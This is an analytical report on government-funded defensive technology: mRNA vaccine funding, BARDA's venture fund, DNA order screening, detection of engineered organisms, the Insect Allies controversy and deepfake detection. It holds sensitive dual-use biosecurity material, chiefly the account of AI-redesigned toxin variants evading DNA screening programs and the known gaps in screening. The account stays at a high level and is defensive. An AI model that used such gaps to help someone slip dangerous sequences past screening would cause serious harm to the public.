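Vaccines are less useful to attackers than flaw-finding software, which a criminal can use to break into a hospital's computers. A state could vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a germ, but for most vaccines the attackers' gain, A, in the net-effect measure D − A is close to zero. Public money spent on a vaccine favors defense if it makes the vaccine available any sooner.

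Other publicly funded work in biology is harder to judge. Software that recognizes dangerous DNA relies on knowledge of what makes it dangerous. Some scientists thought one DARPA program to protect crops looked like a weapons program.

### DARPA's award to Moderna

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for a viral protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize. Only the instructions change from one disease to the next, so work on a new vaccine can begin as soon as researchers have sequenced the virus's genes.

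In October 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna, then a little-known company in Massachusetts, up to $24.6 million over a maximum of five years, after a $0.7 million starter grant that March (Fierce Biotech, *DARPA Awards Moderna Therapeutics a Grant for up to $25 Million*). Moderna (2013) announced the award as money for "antibody-producing drugs", although people often cite it as the origin of the COVID-19 vaccine. Antibodies are proteins the immune system uses to block germs, and the body may need weeks after a vaccination to make enough of them. DARPA wanted to give soldiers the mRNA instructions for a ready-made antibody, which would protect them until a vaccine took effect.

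Animals that received RNA instructions for making an antibody survived exposure to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. DARPA then paid for studies in monkeys, and Moderna used its own money for a safety trial in 22 healthy volunteers, which it reported in 2019. *ADEPT*, DARPA's account of the program, calls this the first human trial of an RNA vaccine. But the trial tested an antibody rather than a vaccine, and the German company CureVac, which the Pentagon had also funded, had begun testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013.

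The award probably helped Moderna's vaccines as well, because a company makes and packages the mRNA in much the same way for both products. But other funders were paying for that work too. These are some of the sums Moderna announced before the pandemic:

| Year | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | DARPA | Up to $25 million | Antibodies that the body makes from mRNA |
| 2015 | Merck, a drug company | $100 million | Rights to five products, and shares |
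| 2015 | Other investors | $450 million | General financing |
| 2016 | Gates Foundation | Up to $20 million | Antibodies to prevent HIV |
| 2016 | BARDA | Up to $125 million | A Zika vaccine |

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is the US agency that pays for medical countermeasures, meaning drugs, vaccines and tests for epidemics and attacks. Its award to Moderna began at $8 million (Moderna, 2016), and the rest depended on progress. In 2015 alone, Moderna announced private funding worth 22 times the maximum of DARPA's award. This funding came after DARPA's award, which may have played some part by certifying the technology to investors, but Merck had its own scientists to judge it.

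### How much credit does the state deserve?

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) used grant databases and contracts to trace $337 million in directly relevant federal spending from 1985 to 2019, in 2022 dollars. BARDA provided $148 million, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $116 million, and DARPA $72 million. The total is a minimum, since it leaves out 603 less closely related NIH grants worth $5.9 billion. DARPA's share may be too high, because some of the money counted as vaccine funding went to antibodies.

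Three companies allow a rough comparison. Moderna had DARPA's support, and regulators authorized its COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use in December 2020. BioNTech, a German company working with Pfizer, received authorization the same month, although Lalani and colleagues list no award to it from DARPA or BARDA before the pandemic. CureVac had Pentagon money before Moderna did, but its first COVID-19 vaccine was only 48% effective in a 2021 trial, and the company withdrew it.

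Both successful vaccines used a chemical change to mRNA that stops the body from reacting violently to it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman developed the change at the University of Pennsylvania, and CureVac left it out. Both vaccines also stabilized the virus's spike protein using a method that NIH scientists and their university partners had worked out from research on another virus. The Canadian government helped pay for the fat droplets that carry mRNA into cells. Basic public research that any company could build on therefore probably did more for the vaccines than DARPA's bet on a particular company.

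Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna and BioNTech had spent years developing the technology and had already tested it in people against other diseases. Awards from DARPA and BARDA paid for some of Moderna's earlier work, but not BioNTech's.

This suggests that without DARPA's award, the first mRNA vaccine would have arrived at about the same time, though perhaps with one supplier instead of two. Even getting a vaccine slightly sooner could have been very valuable. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.7 million a month.

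The government made its largest contribution after the pandemic began, spending another $31.6 billion on the mRNA vaccines by March 2022. It spent 92% of that on doses, and promised to buy many of them before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked.

### The 60-day goal

DARPA's follow-on program, the Pandemic Prevention Platform (P3), began in 2017. Within 60 days of identifying a virus, its teams were to produce a treatment that would start protecting people within three days of a dose, according to IEEE EMBS's *From “ridiculous” DARPA challenge to COVID-19 prevention and treatment*. The four teams came from Duke and Vanderbilt universities and the companies AstraZeneca and AbCellera. According to AbCellera (2018), its contract was worth up to $30 million over four years.

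The method starts with blood from someone who has recovered from the disease. Researchers find the few immune cells whose antibodies block the virus best and read the genes for those antibodies. Under DARPA's plan, doctors would then give patients the genes as DNA or RNA, so nobody would have to grow the antibodies in factory tanks.

COVID-19 arrived two years into the contracts. DARPA (2020) reported that all four teams found antibodies in less than 90 days, work that had traditionally taken several years. However, the 60-day target was also supposed to cover testing and mass production. AbCellera's antibody, bamlanivimab, which Eli Lilly still made in factory tanks, received emergency authorization on November 9, 2020, about ten months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

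The antibody bamlanivimab significantly reduced the risk of illness among nursing home residents and staff, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Study finds DARPA partner AbCellera antibody may help prevent COVID-19* (2021). But in April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its authorization for using the antibody alone, because resistant variants of the virus had become common. Viruses adapt even when no attacker modifies them, and they can easily escape an antibody that attaches to a single spot.

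Regeneron, a company outside P3, received authorization for its own antibody treatment on November 21, 2020, 12 days after bamlanivimab. By that comparison, P3 brought the first authorized antibody forward by less than two weeks. But BARDA had supported Regeneron, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without any public money. P3's teams also produced more than one drug. AstraZeneca developed a longer-lasting combination from Vanderbilt's antibodies. People whose immune systems responded poorly to vaccines could take it from late 2021 until variants made it ineffective too.

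DARPA continued to work on the production delay. In October 2020 Moderna announced an award of up to $56 million from DARPA to develop a mobile factory for mRNA vaccines and drugs. This seems a sensible use of the money, because in the 2020 response the teams had good candidates after 90 days but no doses for the public.

### BARDA's venture fund

BARDA had always worked through contracts until Congress allowed it to use a nonprofit partner that could invest like a venture capital firm. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that as of June 2020 BARDA had no such partner and no experience with one. In 2021 BARDA chose the Global Health Investment Corporation (GHIC), and the two started BARDA Ventures. BioCentury's *BARDA is venturing into global health security* reports that BARDA would provide at least $50 million over five years and up to $500 million over ten, and that GHIC would raise at least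 one dollar from other investors for each dollar from BARDA.

The main vehicle is the Global Health Security Fund, which GHIC formally announced in May 2026. Its other backers include the vaccine coalition CEPI, the drug makers Eli Lilly and Meiji Seika, and the charity Flu Lab, according to Sachs-Wetstone (2026), in *Research Roundup*. In slides from August 2026, GHIC put total commitments at $353 million. If the matching rule still holds, no more than half of that comes from BARDA.

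Only a few holdings are public. MTEC's *Global Health Investment Corporation*, a directory entry from a military medical research consortium, names Biolinq as the first investment under the partnership and also lists Endpoint Health. Biolinq makes a skin patch that measures blood sugar, and Endpoint Health matches treatments to patients with conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Attackers have little use for either product, but the patch is mainly for people with diabetes and would need further work to be useful in an epidemic.

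GHIC calls that further work a "nudge" investment. It buys into a company with a good commercial product and steers the company toward a health-security use outside its main business. GHIC leaves products with no market to grants, including its own four-year, $20 million program. If a nudge works, the public gets a protective use that the company would have ignored; otherwise, it is left with a stake in an ordinary commercial business, such as a diabetes company.

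GHIC also has a category for deals that would not happen "but for" its help, which is a test of additionality, but it does not apply this test to its other three categories. GHIC's best-known results, such as more than 200 million doses of cholera vaccine from a company it backed, come from a separate fund that began in 2012, so they are not evidence about BARDA Ventures.

### The 2025 cancellation

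DARPA, BARDA and NIH supported mRNA for years before regulators approved any product that used it, showing the patience that advocates of state venture capital expect of public money. Moderna's private investors also waited, and they put in more money than the agencies did.

In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), BARDA's parent department, revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for a Moderna vaccine against bird flu, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5 it began winding down BARDA's other mRNA vaccine work, 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several others, and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. The $500 million therefore included some funding that companies had sought but not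 yet been awarded. HHS let two projects near completion, at Arcturus and Amplitude, continue.

The department also told GHIC to stop all equity investments in mRNA. GHIC was supposed to choose companies on their merits as an independent nonprofit with its own staff and outside investors, but the state could still rule out a whole technology.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrongly said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. A year later, the FDA approved the first mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu. Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's position (*The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*).

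Politicians were still arguing over the cancellation in 2026. Sean Kaufman, the president's nominee to lead the agency that oversees BARDA, told a Senate committee that he supported it. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, attacked Kaufman's record on vaccines. CIDRAP's *‘Why would you repeat the damn lies?’ Cassidy asks health security nominee* described the nomination as unlikely to advance without Cassidy's support.

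The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez warned that the government might no longer be a reliable driver of medical innovation, according to AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025). A program with a 10% chance of cancellation each year has only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of lasting seven years, the time from DARPA's award to the COVID-19 vaccine. The $500 million cancellation did the most damage where public money was hardest to replace. Seasonal flu vaccines can survive without BARDA because people buy them every winter, but a vaccine for a bird flu pandemic that may never come has few buyers besides governments.

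BARDA still does this kind of work with other technologies. In May 2026 it was arranging to supply an experimental antibody for people exposed to Bundibugyo ebolavirus, which had no specific vaccine or treatment. Mapp Biopharmaceutical had developed the antibody for a related virus with BARDA's support, and the evidence that it works against Bundibugyo so far comes from the laboratory. Few private investors would have paid for the antibody, because outbreaks are rare and most patients are poor.

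### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that assemble it chemically. Many suppliers first compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a close match, a human expert asks what the customer wants the DNA for. This screening can fail because short sequences can match harmless organisms by chance, and because a sequence with a dangerous function may not resemble anything on the list.

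The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a program called Fun GCAT on this problem from June 2017 to September 2022. Its software predicts what organism a piece of DNA comes from, what the DNA does, and how dangerous it is, using neural networks that have learned the patterns common to sequences with similar functions.

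Contracts went to Battelle, Harvard, Signature Science, SRI International and Virginia Tech. The sums were small by defense standards. Signature Science's first contract was for $2.9 million, according to Intelligence Community News, and its third-phase contract was for $1.9 million, according to ExecutiveBiz.

IARPA's *Fun GCAT* claims a 500-fold gain in computing efficiency over earlier tools and stable performance on sequences shorter than 50 DNA letters. Efficiency matters because suppliers handle many orders and won't pay much to check each one. But IARPA's summary gives no rates for missed threats or false alarms, which would determine whether a supplier could rely on the software.

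The program also ran laboratory tests to find genes that disrupt the immune system, and discovered new functions for dozens of virus genes. Screening tools need this information to detect threats, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus, so A is larger here than for a vaccine. The risk depends mostly on who can read the test results. A DNA supplier can use screening software that flags an order without showing the supplier why.

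### Proteins that AI redesigned

AI software can now design proteins, mostly for use as medicines and industrial enzymes. It can also propose a version of an existing protein that has a different sequence but should fold into nearly the same shape. A toxin redesigned this way might still be poisonous but no longer resemble its entry on a screening list.

In a study published in Science in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested whether DNA screening programs could detect dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. The team used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants. After the team worked with the developers to fix the programs, they caught about 97% of the variants most likely to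 still work.

The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The remaining 3% also matters, because a customer refused by one supplier may try another. Suppliers can reduce that risk by sharing warnings about orders they refuse.

The team handled the discovery as security researchers handle a software flaw. It told suppliers privately, helped with the fix, and published afterward. The most sensitive data went to IBBIS, a nonprofit that checks who is requesting data before releasing it. This is differential access, and it was much easier to arrange than in cybersecurity because a few dozen companies make most of the world's custom DNA, so thousands of hospitals did not have to install anything.

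A company led this work with help from suppliers and a nonprofit, but earlier publicly funded research may have contributed. Battelle, a contractor for IARPA's Fun GCAT, supplied one of the four screening programs. But Battelle also had its own interest in DNA screening, so its contribution was not due entirely to IARPA's funding.

The state can also affect DNA screening through research money it already spends. In 2024 the White House told federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Such a condition costs the government almost nothing and gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it does not bind buyers without federal grants, and a malicious buyer may well not have one. In May 2025 a new administration ordered that the rule be replaced within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

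### Telling engineered organisms from natural ones

DNA screening cannot help once a dangerous organism has spread. Health officials would then want to know whether someone made it, as would governments deciding whether to accuse another state. IARPA's FELIX program funded tools to answer that question. The tools are a way to verify claims that an outbreak was natural.

Genetic engineering can leave traces, such as a gene from an unrelated species or a deletion with unusually clean edges. But microbes also swap genes naturally, so a foreign gene is not proof of engineering. The engineering company Draper says it built a laboratory test for such traces under contracts totaling $7.8 million. Ginkgo Bioworks, Raytheon and Noblis wrote software that searches DNA sequences for them.

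Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not?* (2023) describes an unusually good test of these tools. Three government laboratories made nearly 200 harmless sample organisms, with changes ranging from large insertions to a single altered DNA letter. They gave the teams these alongside natural organisms that nobody had fully sequenced before, so the teams could not look up the answers. Some bacteria had picked up foreign genes naturally, and some flu viruses combined strains that had never circulated in the same place at the same time. The last round included mixtures of up to ten organisms, soil, and material from a cow's gut.

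| Measure | Goal | Single software tools | Tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered organisms detected | 90% | 55–70% | About 72% |
| Natural organisms correctly cleared | 99% | Not given | 99% |

The combined tools met the goal for false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the engineered organisms. Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem when engineered organisms are rare. If officials checked 10,000 samples and ten contained something engineered, the tools would catch about seven of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 15 would be real. Raising the detection rate to 90% would improve that to one in 12, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would improve it to about two in five. Many of the real alarms would come from harmless crops or laboratory strains.

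The tools are more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect a particular organism, because real detections are then less rare. They are not yet good enough for the constant environmental monitoring that one of the Berkeley scientists calls "NORAD for biology", after the command that watches North American skies.

The case for additionality is stronger for FELIX than for the Moderna award. Most of the relevant work in the field took place under the program, according to the forum post *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities?*. Private investors had little reason to pay for it. According to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Early Warning System for Biological Threats*, the company now sells its FELIX software as a service and suggests using it at ports of entry and high-security laboratories. Selling the software is a step toward transition, but it does not show that any port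 has installed it. The forum post adds that many of the results were unpublished. Secrecy makes it harder to design an organism that the tools will miss, but it also makes it harder for other countries to trust the tools' findings.

### Insect Allies

DARPA started Insect Allies in 2016 to protect crops in the middle of a growing season. Breeding a resistant plant takes years, so the program planned to have insects such as aphids carry a modified virus to plants already growing in the field. The virus would change the plants' genes so that they might survive a drought or a new disease, including one an enemy spread on purpose.

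In October 2018, Guy Reeves of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology and four colleagues criticized the program in a *Science* article, "Agricultural Research, or a New Bioweapon System?" They argued that damaging a plant's genes is easier than giving it a useful trait, so a weapon would be simpler to build than the protection DARPA wanted. They also asked why the program needed insects when farmers could spray the virus onto their own fields. Insects can carry the virus from one farm to another, so they make more sense for someone who does not have the farmer's permission. Other states might conclude that the United States was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such arms, and begin similar work.

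DARPA denied that it was making a weapon. The agency said that spraying needs equipment farmers may not have in an emergency, that the teams had to include several independent ways to shut the system down, and that they worked only in sealed greenhouses. University researchers could publish their results, which a secret weapons project would be unlikely to allow. The program's manager, Blake Bextine, acknowledged that any revolutionary technology could have offensive uses but said the program was not pursuing them.

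DARPA's answer about intentions is fairly convincing, but the critics' strongest argument does not depend on intentions. The rule sorts products by what a hostile owner could do with them, and the safeguards in a DARPA team's virus do not protect anyone from a virus that somebody else builds with the published methods. Farmers and regulators would also have to accept the release of insects carrying gene-altering viruses, and many would refuse, so D might be close to zero even if the science worked. An attacker can already ruin crops with existing plant diseases, which limits A, but even a small A could exceed a D near zero.

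DARPA could have removed much of the risk when it wrote the program's goals. A virus that farmers spray onto their own crops and that cannot spread from plant to plant would offer much of the same protection, but an attacker would have to treat an enemy's fields one at a time. The agency could have spent some of the money on sprayers for farmers who did not have them.

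## Media forensics: detecting synthetic images, video and speech

DARPA has funded research on detecting fake images, video and speech since 2016, before cheap AI tools could make deepfakes, such as a video of a politician giving a speech that never happened. Forgers already know which videos are fake, so a detector is of little use to them except for testing their forgeries. Detectors therefore count as protective under the rule used to sort the investment funds' portfolios. It is harder to establish whether they work on the files that people actually receive.

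### From shadows to meaning

The first program, Media Forensics (MediFor), automated checks that forensic experts had made by hand. Its software looked for inconsistencies in lighting, shadows, geometry and metadata (information stored in a file about how and when it was made), according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. If two people stand side by side in a photo but their shadows point in different directions, someone probably pasted one of them in.

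Each check produced an integrity score. Other software combined these scores into one so that analysts could start with the most suspicious files, as program manager Matt Turek explained in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. MediFor also modeled how particular public figures, such as the president, move their heads and faces. Movements that didn't match the person's own could then reveal a fake even if the face was perfect.

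Many detectors look for statistical traces instead. AI image generators commonly build a picture by enlarging a smaller internal one, which leaves a faint, regular pattern in the fine detail. People can't see the pattern, but a neural network can learn to recognize it from thousands of examples. According to DARPA's *SemaFor*, forgers can often fool this method with a little more data or computing power.

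The second program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024 and added a search for mistakes in meaning. Its teams worked on three tasks:

- **Detection:** did somebody generate or alter this item?
- **Attribution:** does it come from the person or organization it seems to come from?
- **Characterization:** did somebody falsify it for a malicious purpose?

In DARPA (2021), Turek gives the example of a news article, with photos and a video, about a protest. Detection software might flag that the buildings in a photo do not match the city in the text. Attribution software might find that the article does not match the style of the newspaper it is attributed to. Characterization software might detect that the changes make a calm crowd look violent. Characterization is the hardest of the three to test because the same altered photo can be satire on one website and propaganda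 on another.

Teams led by Purdue University, SRI International, the software company Kitware and the University of California, Berkeley developed these tools, and Lockheed Martin was to combine them in a prototype. DARPA also hired teams to think like forgers. The chip maker NVIDIA was hired partly to supply software that generates fake media, so some of the program's money funded offensive work to make the tests realistic. NVIDIA was developing such software anyway, so the funding probably helped forgers very little.

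### Does a forger have to get everything right?

SemaFor's founding premise was that a forger must get "every semantic detail correct", while a defender needs to find only one mistake. DARPA's example was a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings.

The premise depends on how often generators make mistakes. Suppose a video contains 20 details that somebody could check, and the generator gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of them right is

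q²⁰

As q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of fakes without mistakes rises from 12% to 82%, and the share a careful defender can expose falls from 88% to 18%.

Even against a poor generator, one visual mistake is weak evidence that a video is fake, because real people wear mismatched earrings and cheap cameras smear moving objects. If each of the 20 checks independently flags 1% of real videos, a defender who treats any single flag as proof will wrongly call 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of real videos fake.

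Generators have improved a good deal since 2020, and *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that their output increasingly defeats traditional checks for semantic mistakes. People now struggle to spot fakes too. In *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), 212 students and 13 AI specialists watched 22 clips and labeled 54.7% of them correctly. Calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%, and the specialists did no better than the students. The test was harder than ordinary viewing because the researchers had cropped some videos and changed the speed of others to remove clues. But even Hany Farid, perhaps the best-known expert in digital forensics, has begun to doubt his own abilities, according to *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, 2026).

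In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested seven detectors that reason about what a video shows, using vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. Six of them caught between 9% and 28% of the fakes at their standard settings, and the seventh labeled nearly everything fake.

The premise holds up better when defenders look beyond the file. The analysts who labeled a large collection of deepfakes from 2024 looked for flaws, but they also searched for the original footage and checked whether its source was trustworthy. A forger can perfect every shadow in a video of a speech but cannot easily supply the recordings that other people in the audience would have made. But searching for those recordings takes time for each item, and SemaFor was meant to save analysts time.

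### What became of the tools

In March 2024, during SemaFor's last phase, DARPA announced a public catalog of its open-source tools and an open contest called AI FORCE. By then the two programs had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods", according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). AI FORCE consisted of short tasks. Entrants had to tell AI-made images from real ones in DARPA's *Challenge 1* and identify the AI model that generated an image in *Challenge 2*. Later tasks covered talking-head videos and synthetic speech.

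A year later the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, agreed to take over AI FORCE and to award research grants at conferences, as DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced. DSRI has also sponsored its own series of contests, called SAFE. A team from Milan won the latest, on edited images, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026).

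In May 2025, Aptima announced a DARPA contract to bring SemaFor's tools to market (Aptima, 2025). The company had run the program's tests, and its new task was to "explore commercial pathways". Biometric Update suggested newsrooms, social media companies and election officials as customers, and browser extensions as a product.

Regular users of the tools are hard to find. DARPA said in 2025 that it was moving them into the US government, but it named no agency. In 2021 it had hired the consulting firm Accenture to assess how SemaFor might work at the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation. The center closed in December 2024, after Congress let its authority lapse. Aptima named no customer in its announcement either. Intelligence agencies may use the tools in secret, but on the public evidence, SemaFor has not come into regular use.

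The clearest use so far is testing other detectors. For DSRI's 2025 speech contest, the organizers adjusted the difficulty until two SemaFor detectors each had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of real items it correctly clears. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 12 teams then scored 0.87 and the second-best 0.77. SemaFor's speech detectors were therefore close to the best available, though the comparison is rough because the organizers used those two detectors' scores to set the difficulty.

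From April 2024, journalists could already check suspicious files for free through the nonprofit TrueMedia.org, whose partners included commercial detection companies such as Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. Private tools had reached some of SemaFor's intended users before the program ended, so it is doubtful that the Aptima contract will add much. The research money from 2016 is more likely to have funded work that would not otherwise have been done, since few customers would have paid for deepfake detection then.

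### Tests on fakes in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is an important test of detectors that uses files TrueMedia and social media users flagged as suspicious during 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labeled the files as real or fake and discarded any they could not settle.

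These tests usually measure a detector by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

The average AUC of open-source detectors was 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on the 2024 collection than on the older datasets their developers had used. For video, the researchers report a fall of 50%, although the scores in their table work out to about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector with an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance at telling real from fake.

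The best commercial detectors were right 78% of the time for video, 82% for images and 89% for audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labelers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are right at least 90% of the time, but they base this on how often two labelers agreed, and both labelers could have made the same mistake.

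Retraining on part of the new collection made the best open-source detectors much more accurate. They were then right 75% of the time for video and 86% for audio, close to the commercial products. The companies' main advantage may therefore be recent examples rather than better methods. A public agency could supply recent examples every year for much less than it would cost to invent new detectors.

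Deepfake detectors were still failing outside the laboratory in 2026. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All eight did worse than on standard datasets, and one fell from 99% accuracy to 69%. Logos and text laid over the picture cause some of the errors. In a separate test, adding a semi-transparent logo or text cut one detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 65.8%.

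Reposting does at least as much damage. Each time someone uploads a video, the platform's compression removes fine detail, including the traces that many detectors need. Liu and colleagues simulated this by putting 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake, through up to 20 rounds of compression modeled on TikTok, WhatsApp, Instagram and other services. They then tested 18 detectors, allowing each to wrongly flag 1% of the real videos, and none caught more than 15% of the fakes. The researchers made the fakes themselves, so they knew which videos were fake, but the results may not hold for the mix of fakes that people see.

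Trapeznikov and colleagues tested the same weakness in DSRI's 2025 video contest, which drew more than 600 entries from 12 teams. The entrants never saw the test videos, which came from 13 generators and 21 sources of real footage. The table compares the winning detector with several others.

| Detector | AUC on easier material | AUC on harder material | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | Files flagged in 2024 |
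| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | Files flagged in 2024 |
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | Files flagged in 2024 |
| Contest winner (video) | 0.93 | 0.82 | Compression, resizing, added text and similar changes |
| WaveRep (video) | 0.93 | About 0.5 | Five simulated reposts |

Several of the contest's best entries were trained on output from few or none of the contest's generators and still recognized most of the fakes those generators produced. A detector therefore does not always need examples from every new AI model. But when a video was played on a screen and filmed with another camera, which anyone with a webcam can do, the average AUC of the top five teams fell from 0.88 to 0.62.

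Commercial products remain the best choice for a typical buyer. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors and general AI models on 100 difficult images, and the commercial services had the best median score. Accuracy can be misleading on this test because 79 of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate. The test is also a poor measure of false alarms, because it included only 21 real images and one mistake changes the rate by almost five percentage points.

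### When one item in 1,000 is fake

As in the search for engineered organisms, false alarms are the main problem when fakes are rare. Suppose a social media company checks 100,000 videos, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake. Its detector is right 95% of the time for both real and fake videos.

| | Flagged as fake | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real videos | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
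| All videos | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged videos are fake, or about one in 54. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the company must pay for 424 hours of work to find the 95 fakes.

In general, if p is the share of items that are fake, t the share of fakes the detector catches, and f the share of real items it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

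In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no detector in the video contest could work with a false alarm rate below 1%. The best detector in Liu and colleagues' test caught 14% of the fakes at a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of the company's 100,000 videos, it would flag 14 fakes and 999 real ones.

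The result depends heavily on p, the share of content that is fake. Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If he is right, 95% of the alarms on that content would be correct. But a platform has to screen every upload, most of which hardly anyone watches, and the share of fakes among all uploads may be very different.

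A newsroom is in a better position than a platform to use a detector. Suppose its fact-checkers examine only videos that already look suspicious, and a fifth of those are fake. Out of 1,000 such videos, the 95% detector would flag 190 fakes and 40 real ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would then be useful as one piece of evidence among several, though the fact-checkers would still need a copy of the video that had not been reposted five times.

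### Prizes, purchases and public tests

Other agencies have spent much less on the problem. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, split $35,000 among the three winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge. One proposed to detect cloned speech. The other two tried to avoid the need for later detection. DeFake adds small distortions to a recording so that software cannot clone the voice well, and OriginStory is a microphone that checks whether a living person is speaking. A prize this small can publicize an idea but cannot pay to turn it into a product. The same year, Britain's Home Office ran a Deepfake Detection Challenge to bring companies and universities together with the police and other public bodies that might use their tools.

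In December 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit agreed to pay Hive $2.4 million over two years for deepfake detection. This is better evidence of a government user than anything DARPA has announced about SemaFor, but the product already existed on the commercial market.

The US Department of Homeland Security tests products instead. It runs trials of the software that banks and agencies use to check a customer's identity online, typically by comparing a selfie with an identity document. According to *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026), the trials now cover deepfake detection, and the department plans to name the companies when it publishes the next round's results. Names would help buyers considerably. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial detectors, but contracts required them to keep the companies anonymous. Testing is a sensible use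 of public money because a fair test is a public good.

### Signed records and watermarks

Companies have also developed ways to mark files at creation, so that nobody has to search for traces later. One is a signed provenance record, for which a camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Editing software can add a signed note of each change. The leading standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

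The other method is a watermark, such as Google's SynthID. The AI generator adds an invisible signal to every image or video it makes, and a matching program can detect that signal.

A signed record mainly helps show that a file is genuine, so its value depends on how many genuine files have one. The same 100,000 videos can illustrate this, assuming that none of the 100 fakes has a trustworthy signature.

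| Share of real videos with a signature | Unsigned real videos | Share of unsigned videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94,905 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 50% |

If few cameras sign their files, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a file is fake. Even if 95% of real videos were signed, a missing signature would be only about as informative as an alarm from the 95% detector. But a news agency can sign its own footage today, and its customers can check that footage whether or not anyone else signs theirs.

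Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both methods depend on voluntary adoption and do nothing about the unmarked files already in circulation. Some good video generators, including Wan and Hunyuan, are open source, so a forger can run a copy that adds no watermark. Websites often strip a file's metadata, including the signed record, when somebody uploads it. A signature also doesn't prove that a scene was real, because somebody can point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake.

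Public money was not essential for inventing either method, and the main obstacle now is getting them adopted. A government could help by digitally signing its own videos and buying cameras that sign what they record. This would help attackers little, because even with the full published standard they cannot forge a signature without the secret key.

### Practice for forgers

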